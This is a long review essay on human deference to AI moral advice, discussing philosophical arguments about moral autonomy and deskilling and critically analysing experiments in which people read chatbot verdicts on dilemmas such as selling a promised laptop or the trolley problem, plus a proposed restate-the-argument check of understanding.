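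- People should be able to justify what they do to one another with reasons that are really their own.
- Societies need people who think independently in order to correct mistaken norms.
- Those who live under moral norms should see the point of them, since the norms are so important and nobody can opt out.
- People need to keep up their skill at moral reasoning.

Deferring to AI could make mistaken moral norms especially hard to correct. Someone who defers does nothing to catch the source's mistakes and helps to spread them. When people defer to their own priests and friends, the mistakes differ. If a large part of the population deferred to the same few models, they could all make the same mistake, and fewer people would be in a position to notice.

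Knutzen argues, against Enoch, that we don't have to live the morally safest life. A parent may raise her own child even if someone else would do it slightly better, and adults let children make moral decisions knowing they will sometimes be wrong. This is persuasive when little is at stake, but Knutzen leaves open exactly how much risk one may impose on others for the sake of thinking for oneself. On Knutzen's view, Paul did nothing very bad if he needed an answer about the laptop today, though it would be worse if he still had only the AI's word for it next year.

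### Advisors that prompt thought

If the problem is indefinite reliance on the AI, its designers might be able to reduce it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes and colleagues apply their contrast between telling and showing to the design of artificial moral advisors. An authority machine issues verdicts for people to follow, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An inspiration machine helps people make up their own minds, for example by asking why they might choose the vegan pizza. The difference matters to Landes and colleagues because they want advisors to make people morally better, which they think requires better motives. Someone who obeys an authority machine may act well, but if the machine stops working, he is no better than he was before he had it.

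Relying on an AI's moral verdicts might even make a person worse at moral judgment. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues compare this to research suggesting that people who constantly use GPS become worse at finding their way. Losing that skill may be worth the convenience, but they think moral skills are valuable in themselves, so no gain elsewhere would make up for losing them.

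The comparison with navigation makes moral deskilling plausible but is not evidence that it happens. Navigation is a separate activity that people can hand over almost completely, whereas they make moral judgments all day, mostly without consulting anything. Landes and colleagues also mention research in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI systems played. The effect on a person's skill may therefore depend on whether they study the AI's answers or just use them.

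Landes and colleagues sort others' designs for AI moral advisors into three types. "Exhaustive" advisors would make moral decisions for people. "Auxiliary" advisors would apply values the user had chosen and warn of biases. "Socratic" advisors, which Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, would question users and leave the decision to them. Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic type.

Landes and colleagues object to auxiliary advisors, which are very like the priest who weighs your own values for you. Howell finds that priest only somewhat troubling, because the verdict at least fits your existing values and feelings. Landes and colleagues are worried for much the same reason, since an advisor that takes your values as given never makes you question them. If your values are bad, it will help you act on them more consistently.

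Socratic advisors have drawbacks too. Thinking about moral questions is tiring, and having your inconsistencies pointed out can be unpleasant. Landes and colleagues add that users must take the advisor seriously enough to engage with it, but not so seriously that they just obey. Questions are also of little use to someone who must act in the next minute, or whose reasoning is the problem. Sliwa's couple could answer thoughtful questions about fairness and still persuade themselves that the richer parents ought to pay. The case for a Socratic advisor is strongest when people have time to think and a mistake would do little harm, which is also when Knutzen's presumption against deferring is hardest to override.

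### Bad for the person, or poor evidence?

Deferring on a moral question may be fine for the person who does it and still make their agreement poor evidence that the verdict is right. Howell describes a man called Gary who wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own judgment, so he looks up every moral question on an app called Google Morals. Howell thinks Gary is missing something, while Enoch might admire him. But even if Gary deserves admiration, his agreement gives us no further reason to think the app is correct, because he would have accepted the opposite answer just as readily.

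Another of Howell's characters, Alastair, is an accomplished ethicist who has thought everything through for himself but reached false conclusions because of a subtle mistake. He does not have Gary's failing. If Alastair considers an AI's argument on its merits and agrees with it, his agreement is a second opinion, though it may be mistaken. So even someone who accepts everything Enoch, Sliwa and Sreenivasan say in defence of deference needs to know whether the people who endorse an AI's verdict are more like Gary or Alastair before counting their agreement as support for the verdict.

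## Do people who follow AI moral advice respond to its reasons?

Researchers can test whether people who take an AI's advice are more like Gary or Alastair by keeping the verdict the same and changing the reasons. People like Alastair should follow the advice less when its reasons are missing or bad, while people like Gary should follow it either way. Several versions of this experiment have produced conflicting results.

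### The laptop experiments

The dilemma about your uncle and the laptop comes from a set that Landes and colleagues used in the three studies of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In another dilemma, you decide whether to skip a birthday party you had agreed to attend so that you can see your favourite band. In each, one option serves your own interests and the other serves someone else's. UK residents used a slider to mark what they thought should be done, and the researchers scored their answers from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

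In the first study, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote a selfish and an altruistic version of the advice. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice called the $300 offer "a fair market opportunity" and predicted that your uncle would understand. The altruistic advice appealed to trust, integrity and your uncle's gratitude. People who read altruistic advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more altruistic than people who read selfish advice. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

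The second study, with 490 people, gave some participants a much stronger reason to distrust the AI by having it first give foolish answers to other questions. An incompetent AI usually gives bad advice, so when people ignore one, they may be reacting to either the AI or its advice. Showing the AI's incompetence on other questions avoided this problem.

Participants judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then helped test a supposedly experimental system called AdviceAI. They typed in two problems of their own, read its answers, and read its advice on another dilemma. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give half the participants useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When one person in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three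 varieties of potted plant. Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, this time with the advice GPT-4o had written for the first study, and gave a second judgment.

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of AdviceAI's advice at −33 after two foolish answers and 38 after two useful ones. But both groups followed its advice on the dilemma. The published figures imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way after useful answers and about 11 after foolish ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the foolish answers could have weakened the advice's influence a little, but not by much.

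Other research also finds that people's opinion of an advisor is a poor predictor of whether they will follow its advice. According to a summary of *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisors more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisors across four studies.

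So most people in these studies were probably not following the AI because of its record. But that doesn't mean its reasons convinced them. A sensible passage can win someone's trust by itself. By the end of the second study, participants who had seen the foolish answers rated the quality of AdviceAI's advice at about 0 instead of −33, presumably because the last advice they read was sensible. They may have decided that this advice was right without thinking much about why.

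### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study, with 663 people, addressed this by varying the reasons. AdviceAI first gave everyone useful answers and then recommended the selfish option, which had moved people more than the altruistic one in the second study. Each participant read one of three versions of the recommendation.

| Version | What it contained, in the laptop case | Average shift |
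|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The four selfish sentences from the first study | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | A recommendation to sell for more money, then a restatement of the dilemma | 6.9 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient, and fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price | 6.9 points towards the altruistic option |

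The figure for good reasons is an estimate from the other averages that Landes and colleagues report. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons pushed people away from the option AdviceAI recommended.

Participants did notice how good the reasons were. They rated the good-reasons version highest for supporting its recommendation, and its readers were more likely than readers of the version without reasons to say it had made them rethink. Participants largely denied that AdviceAI had affected their answers and rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change.

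Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice, but case by case. They suggest that people look over an answer for obvious faults and go along with it if they find none. They call this the "seems good enough" heuristic and compare it to how people use AI-written code. People check that the code won't obviously fail, but not closely enough to have an informed opinion about whether it will work.

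This could well describe how many people use chatbots, and it explains why absurd reasons hurt when missing ones didn't. But the experiment doesn't establish it, mainly because the version meant to have no reasons still gave one. It recommended that you "sell the laptop for more money", which states the main reason for selling. It then repeated that your uncle had offered $200 and that you could get $300 online. Anyone can see how that supports selling, and supplying the reason for a verdict is one of Hills's six abilities. The good-reasons version added only some uses for the extra $100 and a guess about your uncle's reaction. Since the two versions gave readers nearly the same material, they should have nearly the same effect, even on people who respond only to reasons.

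The restatement was also less neutral than Landes and colleagues intended. It described your uncle's offer as "a financial transaction" and the online price as "a new opportunity". This wording makes selling to the stranger sound more acceptable, like a business decision rather than a broken promise to a relative.

Still, participants had read about both offers before they gave their first judgment, so the recommendation itself probably had some effect. Some people may have counted AdviceAI's opinion as evidence, which is deference. Others may have reconsidered the argument for selling and found it stronger than they had thought, which isn't deference by Howell's definition. Either could produce an average shift of 7 points.

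The comparison is also imprecise. Good reasons moved people about 3 points more than no reasons, but a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true difference between about −1 and 7 points. Good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The same selfish advice, after the same kind of useful answers, moved people about 18 points in the second study and about 10 in the third. With that much variation between studies, a difference of a few points is hard to detect.

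The backfire is hard to explain. The extra $100 is as good a reason to sell after you have read about the squirrels as before, so someone who cared only about reasons should not have moved, and neither should someone who simply stopped trusting AdviceAI. Perhaps participants took such a bad defence of selling as a sign that there was no better one, or wanted to distance themselves from a ridiculous argument. People may also become slightly more altruistic when they judge the same dilemma twice. No group in the third study reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from judging it again. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire and advise caution about it.

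Finally, nobody in the three studies had to explain the verdict, apply it to another case or defend it. In the third study, participants answered five questions about the advice, such as whether it raised anything they hadn't considered. Their answers reflect their beliefs about their own thinking, and there is evidence that such beliefs are unreliable.

### An easy way out

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested its influence on people's judgments about the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version you can switch it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. ChatGPT had argued for sacrificing one life to save five under one wording of the question and against it under another. Participants read one of its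 answers and then gave their own judgment.

Participants' judgments leaned towards whichever answer they had read, but 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without advice. If they were right, the judgments they thought they would have made should have been about the same whichever answer they read. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have favoured it anyway. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

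The researchers conclude that participants underestimated ChatGPT's influence, which seems right. That doesn't show that participants were deferring, because a good argument can seem so obvious once you have heard it that you think you always believed it. But if people can't tell whether the advice changed their minds, we should not expect them to know whether the argument or its source did.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a later experiment testing whether ChatGPT's arguments explain its influence. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Justification optional*, but the team ran it in May 2023 with answers ChatGPT had given in December 2022. All 1,269 participants, who were in the US, judged the bridge version. Half read ChatGPT's full answer, and half read only the sentence containing its advice. Some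 believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a moral advisor. This table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

| Supposed source | Advised to push, with argument | Advised to push, without argument | Advised not to push, with argument | Advised not to push, without argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

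The advice had a large effect, but the argument made no significant difference. This was true for both sources, so it is not specific to chatbots. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing and welcome any advice, reasoned or not, as an easy way out. In the published version, they propose only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

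The explanation is plausible for trolley problems, where both options are terrible. But the researchers did not measure distress or relief, and they had no easier dilemma for comparison. It would also fit the laptop case less well, since $100 would distress few people. The bare advice again included some reasoning, because the transcript showed the question put to ChatGPT, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", along with the answer. So people who saw only a sentence recommending the sacrifice had still read the main reason for it. The short version left out the argument against using a person to stop a trolley, but most people reject pushing the stranger without hearing that argument.

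Krügel and colleagues also think that people justify their choices after making them. People who followed ChatGPT's full answer rated it more plausible than people who followed the same answer from a moral advisor did (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). But they rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the others rated the advisor's (2.79 against 3.19). The researchers infer that people who couldn't put their choice down to trust in an authority told themselves that the argument had convinced them.

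A simpler explanation doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. People who don't think much of ChatGPT's authority have less reason to follow its advice unless the advice seems right, so those who followed it would tend to be the ones who already found it plausible. Among all participants, including those who did not follow the advice, the gap in plausibility was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76), as one would expect if much of the difference came from who chose to follow.

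*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the idea of an easy way out. The researchers asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan to judge both trolley problems, then showed them an argument by GPT-4o for the opposite view. About a third reversed their judgment in each case. People who had found the dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse, and in the switch version so were people with little confidence in their first answer. General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse.

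Tamura and colleagues think that some participants used the "seems good enough" heuristic, particularly older people with lower cognitive scores, who reversed more often in the bridge version. But an argument should also move people who find a question hard, if they are reasoning well. Everyone who reconsidered had seen a counterargument, so the study can't show whether the arguments mattered. Some people would presumably have changed their answers if the experimenter had only reminded them of their first one and asked again.

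### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. At a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, they adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people often went along with a group that was plainly wrong. The 165 participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas, and most participants heard someone or something else answer first. On 12 of the dilemmas, those answers went against the usual moral view.

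One group heard the answers from six people on a video call, all working for the researchers. Another heard them from what seemed to be an AI but was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. A third heard the same apparent AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. Participants in these three groups gave their own answer aloud and then entered it on a private form. A control group judged alone.

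The researchers measured conformity by how far each person's answers were from a set of reference answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons, and 1.12 for a group of six people who all agreed. The AI had much more influence when it gave reasons, about as much as the human group.

The scoring is not entirely clear. Venerina and colleagues say that they derived the reference answers from the control group, but also that the AI's answers opposed the control group's. A small distance from the reference answers indicates conformity only if those were the AI's answers. If they were the control group's, a small distance would mean that people had resisted the AI. It is also unclear which side the AI took. The researchers describe its answers as deontological, meaning based on moral rules, but one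 of their sample justifications counts lives saved, and a participant who complained about the AI said it did the same.

The interviews make the researchers' reading more likely. People who heard only bare answers tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained, and one called it "a soulless machine". People who heard reasons were more impressed. One said that the AI "probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him", and another said that it had made things clearer. The researchers offer these interviews only as illustrations, but they suggest two ways in which reasons could have worked. The explanation seems to have helped the participant who found things clearer. The other sounds like Paul, who is more willing to trust a source that seems to know its subject.

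### Why the results conflict

Assuming Venerina and colleagues scored conformity as they intended, several differences could explain why reasons mattered in the Moscow experiment but not in the others.

The most important difference is probably how strange the answers sounded without an explanation. A reader can easily see why someone would recommend taking $300 instead of $200. But the AI in the Russian study gave a dozen answers that the researchers had chosen for going against common moral views, and when it gave no explanation, participants attributed the answers to poor training. On the "seems good enough" account, such an answer fails the quick check on its own but passes when a sentence of moral philosophy is added. If so, the two results don't conflict, and both would be examples of conditional deference.

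Krügel and colleagues' results are a problem for this explanation. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, yet 77% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push him, given without reasons, agreed with it. But these participants saw only one answer. Someone who reads one unusual verdict might take it for a considered opinion, but someone who hears twelve in a row is more likely to think the machine is broken. A useful test would be to give people a series of unusual verdicts, with and without reasons.

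The way people received the advice may also have mattered. Participants in the British and American studies read it on a screen, where they could reread the dilemma and fill in a missing reason themselves. Participants in the Russian study heard it and had to answer aloud in front of an experimenter, which left less time to work out what reason there might be for the advice.

Reasons also make a message longer and can make it sound more learned. Landes and colleagues padded the bare recommendation to match the length of the others, but Venerina and colleagues did not. One of their justifications cited "the principle of double effect", a doctrine about whether one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good. A participant might find this impressive without following it. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Krügel and colleagues cut the argument and the shorter advice worked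 just as well.

Chance is another possibility. The Russian study had about 41 people in each group, whereas Landes and colleagues had about 220 for each version of the advice and Krügel and colleagues had more than 280 for each combination of source and argument. Small studies that find a large effect often overestimate it. The two larger studies should carry more weight, but they show only that arguments add little when the reason is already obvious from the dilemma, or when people know the question well enough to think of reasons themselves. We don't yet know what happens when the AI offers a consideration that the reader would not have thought of.

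### Sincere belief and understanding

Venerina and colleagues believe that the AI's reasons changed participants' minds. In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they entered privately, so many people were only going along with the others. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% differed.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Each version moved people towards its own approach. Two weeks later, participants judged the dilemmas again without the AI, and most of the change remained. Lyu and colleagues similarly take this persistence as evidence that people had internalised the arguments.

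Both findings are good evidence that people meant what they said, but neither shows whether they understood it. Paul also means it when he says you should keep your promise, and he would write the same on a private form. He might still believe it in two weeks because he remembers the AI's verdict or his own. The participants in Lyu and colleagues' study judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some could have repeated their earlier answers. The study also did not vary whether the AI gave reasons, so it is hard to attribute the results to the AI's arguments in particular.

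There is some evidence that people care about an advisor's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended what the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. Another made the same recommendation but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. For example, it might tell someone who cares most about their family to take a promotion because the extra money would help the children.

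When choosing which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, people picked the third, which shared their values but disagreed with their likely choice, 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. If they were only checking for obvious faults, we might expect them to choose about equally, since all three replies were sensible. The preference suggests that some people wanted something to think about, but it was modest and weakened when people chose an advisor for new tasks. Park and colleagues also inferred what participants would do in each dilemma from the questionnaire instead of asking them. And people who wanted to hear an argument may not have been moved by it.

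### What group averages can't show

Even a perfect version of these experiments would not show why each person changed their mind. Suppose that 100 people read only the AI's verdict that you should keep your promise, and 30 change their minds because they trust the AI. Another 100 people read the verdict with a reason, and 30 of them also change their minds. The researchers would find no difference between the groups. But perhaps 20 of the 30 in the second group found the reason convincing, and would have relied on trust if they had seen only the verdict. The reason would then have changed why most of the 30 accepted the verdict, but not how many people accepted it.

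The averages also combine people who reacted very differently. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people who read selfish advice changed their answer by an average of 22 points in either direction. The standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was 27 points. Because the size of a change can't be less than zero, a standard deviation this large means that many people moved only a little while some moved a long way. Those who moved a long way could mostly have been deferring even if most participants were not, or the reverse.

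A clear difference between the groups would not settle the matter either. Reasons can persuade people who don't understand them, because an advisor who gives reasons seems more competent. Paul might ignore an AI's bare verdict but accept the same verdict when it comes with a sentence about double effect that he doesn't understand. In the study by Venerina and colleagues, he would add to the evidence that reasons matter. Ruth might read a bare recommendation to keep the promise, think of your uncle's plans on her own, and change her mind. A study that treats a shift without stated reasons as a sign of deference would misclassify her.

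## Can asking people to restate the argument show that they understand it?

Researchers can take the AI's answer away and ask each person to explain why its verdict is right, instead of comparing groups. Paul should find this harder than Ruth.

### How the check works

Before anyone takes part, the researchers divide the AI's argument into parts. The premises of the laptop argument are that your uncle relied on the promise and that a better offer does not release you from it. The argument also needs a link from these premises to the verdict, which is that your uncle made plans around your word, so if you sell to someone else, he bears the consequences of your change of mind. The AI didn't state this link, so readers have to work it out themselves.

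Participants read the AI's answer and say whether they agree. The researchers then take the text away and ask them to explain in their own words why you should keep the promise. Two scorers read each explanation without knowing who wrote it or what that person thinks of AI. They give one point for each premise and up to two for the link. Three possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Premises (out of 2) | Link (out of 2) |
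|---|---|---|
| "A promise is a promise. You have to keep your word." | 0 | 0 |
| "Your uncle was depending on the agreement, and a higher bid from someone else does not free you from your commitment. Honouring it is therefore the right thing to do." | 2 | 0 |
| "He's probably stopped looking for a laptop because you said he could have yours. If you back out, he has to start again so that you can make $100. And if promises ended whenever somebody offered more, there'd be no point in making them." | 2 | 2 |

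The first answer is a slogan that would fit any promise, even one that nobody cares about any more. The second only rewords the AI's answer, using "therefore" instead of explaining the link between the reason and the conclusion. Paul could have written it, though a careless scorer might mark it highest because it is the most polished. The third explains how your uncle is relying on the promise and who would lose out.

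A low score can be unfair to people who don't bother to state the obvious. Ruth might say only that he's counting on it, which would earn her one point out of four. So the researchers should ask everyone the same follow-up question, such as "Why does it matter that he's counting on it?" Ruth could fill in the rest, while Paul would probably repeat himself.

Some people will give a good reason that the AI never mentioned, such as that backing out would cause a family row. Scorers should record this separately, because it suggests that the person has their own grounds for the verdict. Others could give the AI's reasons without having read them, since the laptop case is easy, so the researchers need a comparison group that reads only the verdict. If that group explains the verdict equally well, good explanations still suggest understanding, but they don't show that it came from the AI's argument.

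Scoring the parts of an argument is safer than judging whether it is convincing. In three experiments reported in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did. Similarly, a scorer who would happily sell to the stranger might mark everyone down because of that view.

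Scorers will still disagree about some restatements. Lin (2007), in *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*, summarises a study by Davis and colleagues in which 395 patients looked at pill bottle labels and described how they would take the medicine. Three doctors who knew nothing about the patients marked the 1,975 answers right or wrong and disagreed on 147, about 7%. Five more reviewers settled those by majority vote. Moral arguments will surely produce more disagreement than pill labels.

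### Why not ask people whether they understand?

Asking people whether they understand the verdict would take much less effort, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, tells doctors not to ask patients whether they understand, because patients are likely to say yes either way. Some are probably being polite, but people also misjudge their own understanding.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this misjudgment the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants used a 7-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms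 more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

An experiment in Fisher and Keil's *The Illusion of Argument Justification* is closer to an argument about a promise than the zip example is. They asked people to rate how well they could justify their position on an issue, had them write the argument, and then asked them to rate themselves again. People had overestimated themselves, especially on issues they cared strongly about. Someone with firm feelings about family promises may therefore be a poor judge of how well she could defend her position.

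People may overestimate their understanding because they answer an easier question than the one they are asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. If you ask Paul whether he understands why you should keep the promise, he might check only whether he knows what you should do.

Self-ratings of understanding aren't reliable even after people have tried to explain. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated things. So if Paul becomes less confident after writing about the laptop, he may just feel more modest in general. The quality of his explanation is better evidence of his understanding than the change in his confidence.

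*Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to politics. After people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect. The finding became popular because it seemed to offer a cure for extremism.

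FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, records that two later teams failed to replicate the finding that explaining a policy makes people's positions less extreme. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three replications with about 1,050 people in total and found none of the key effects. Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people who explained their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. But Crawford and Ruscio's participants did report less understanding after explaining a policy. The restating check relies only on this part of the finding, because it can work if explanations reveal gaps in understanding, even if nobody changes their mind.

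The failed replications also make the contrast between explaining and listing reasons a weak guide to wording the question. A simpler argument for asking people to explain how the reasons support the verdict is that a list of reasons can leave out how they support it.

### Explaining what a chatbot taught you

Getting answers from an AI may make people more overconfident. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and that this feeling could be stronger when they see the source as an authority.

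Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from an AI summary or an ordinary web search, then wrote advice about it. Those who read AI summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, even when the core facts were identical. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people, who didn't know how the writers had learned, rated the AI group's advice as less helpful and informative and were less willing to follow it.

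Writing advice in your own words is close to restating an argument, so many people who agree with an AI's moral verdict will probably explain it superficially. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People deciding what to do about their own uncle might try harder.

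The AI group in those experiments reported that their knowledge was shallower, but participants in a smaller study seemed less aware of their limits. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, mostly students, spent a few minutes learning an academic concept with a chatbot. They then rated their understanding and wrote an explanation, which a researcher graded against a marking scheme. People who used an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 for their explanations. Those who used a version built around "future-self explanations" rated themselves slightly lower, at 4.32, and explained the concept better, scoring 2.36.

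The difference in explanation scores could be due to chance, since each group had only about 21 people. Everyone also used some kind of chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the overconfidence. But asking the first group whether they understood the concept would have produced a very misleading answer.

Other evidence is more favourable to chatbots. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which generally found that language models helped students learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 participants and finds a moderate average gain in knowledge, but rates the certainty of this result as very low because the trials varied so much. Students may gain more than other users because they expect an exam and have a reason to work through the material,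 whereas someone who asks an AI about a laptop can stop once they get a sensible answer.

### What doctors have learned from asking

Doctors have used a version of this check, called "teach-back", for years. The doctor explains a treatment and asks the patient to put it in their own words. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends asking, for example, "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" If the patient only repeats the doctor's words, they may not have understood, so the doctor explains it differently and asks again.

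AHRQ lets patients look at a handout while they answer, provided they don't read it aloud, because the aim is not to test their memory. Taking away the AI's text prevents copying, but it also tests memory to some extent, so it may penalise someone who followed the argument and has forgotten part of it. A reasonable compromise would be to let people keep a note of the facts, such as the promise and the two prices, but not the argument.

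Trials of teach-back are of limited help here. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. Programmes that included teach-back most consistently helped parents to give the right dose of medicine, but most of these programmes also included other help, such as pictures or measuring syringes. One trial compared the same counselling with and without teach-back and found no significant difference in how accurately parents measured out toothpaste. A separate meta-analysis of adults found no consistent effect on knowledge.

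These trials tested whether teach-back helps people learn, but a researcher who wants to tell Ruth from Paul needs to know whether it detects people who haven't understood. It could do that even if it didn't help them learn. The evidence on detection is mostly anecdotal. AHRQ quotes a staff member at a children's practice who "had no idea" that a mother didn't understand the instructions until asking her what she would do at home and finding that she couldn't repeat them.

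The study that Lin summarises shows that people can restate instructions correctly and still fail to apply them. Patients who could correctly state the instructions for a cough medicine then had to count out a day's pills, and those who read less well were less likely to count out the right number. AHRQ accordingly advises doctors to have patients demonstrate a dose as well as describe it. The equivalent for a moral argument would be to ask people to apply it to another case.

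### Explaining an argument you reject

Even a perfect explanation doesn't show that the person agrees with the argument. Philosophy lecturers often explain arguments they think are bad. Someone could write the third answer in the table and still think you should take the $300. Someone else could write it and accept the verdict only because the AI gave it, while doubting that $100 matters so little.

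The remedy is to ask people, after they explain the argument, whether they accept each premise and whether the premises are enough to settle the question. This would identify the lecturers, who have no reason to hide their disagreement. It would be less useful for identifying people who accept the premises but rely on the AI anyway, because they would have to know why they agree. Krügel and colleagues' participants were poor judges of whether ChatGPT had influenced them at all.

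### Giving reasons for a view you never held

People may also make up their reasons on the spot. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated statements of general principle, while others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor emails to fight crime and terrorism.

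The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered reversed versions of those statements. A researcher then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

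Participants failed to notice about half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Even when participants had chosen 1 or 9, the strongest ratings, they missed almost a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral views were no better at noticing. Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Judging by the ratings on which all three agreed, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

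This is a serious problem for the restating check. Suppose Paul has accepted the verdict on trust and a researcher asks him why you should keep the promise. He may assume he had a reason, look for one, and come up with the third answer in the table. If the AI had told him to sell the laptop, he might have explained that verdict just as well.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because thoughtful people know arguments on both sides of public controversies and can feel torn. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of what they saw was flexibility and openness to change. They revealed the trick at the end, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would have lasted.

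Improvising an explanation might also change what Paul believes, or why he believes it. If he looks for a reason and thinks of your uncle's plans, he may see their importance for the first time and stop deferring. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite research by Chi and colleagues in which students who explained material to themselves did better on later tests. So a good answer may show that the person understands now without showing that they understood when they agreed.

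Researchers can ask people for their views and reasons before the AI answers, to see what it added. They can also randomly give some participants the opposite advice. If people told "sell it" explain that advice as fluently as people told "keep the promise" explain theirs, a fluent explanation is little evidence of why any of them agreed.

A third idea is to secretly reverse people's recorded verdicts and treat those who don't notice as deferring. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to adopt a similar test of whether an attitude is real, because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no real opinion on the best-known moral issues in their country.

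### When the explanation is poor, or someone else's

The check can also fail people who understand. Julie, who reliably does the right thing but can't say why, would get the same score as someone who had only memorised a slogan. Skilled people often have trouble explaining what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o transcripts of maths tutoring and had it write out the steps expert tutors use to decide how to respond to a student. The experts found their skill harder to put into words, as the title suggests.

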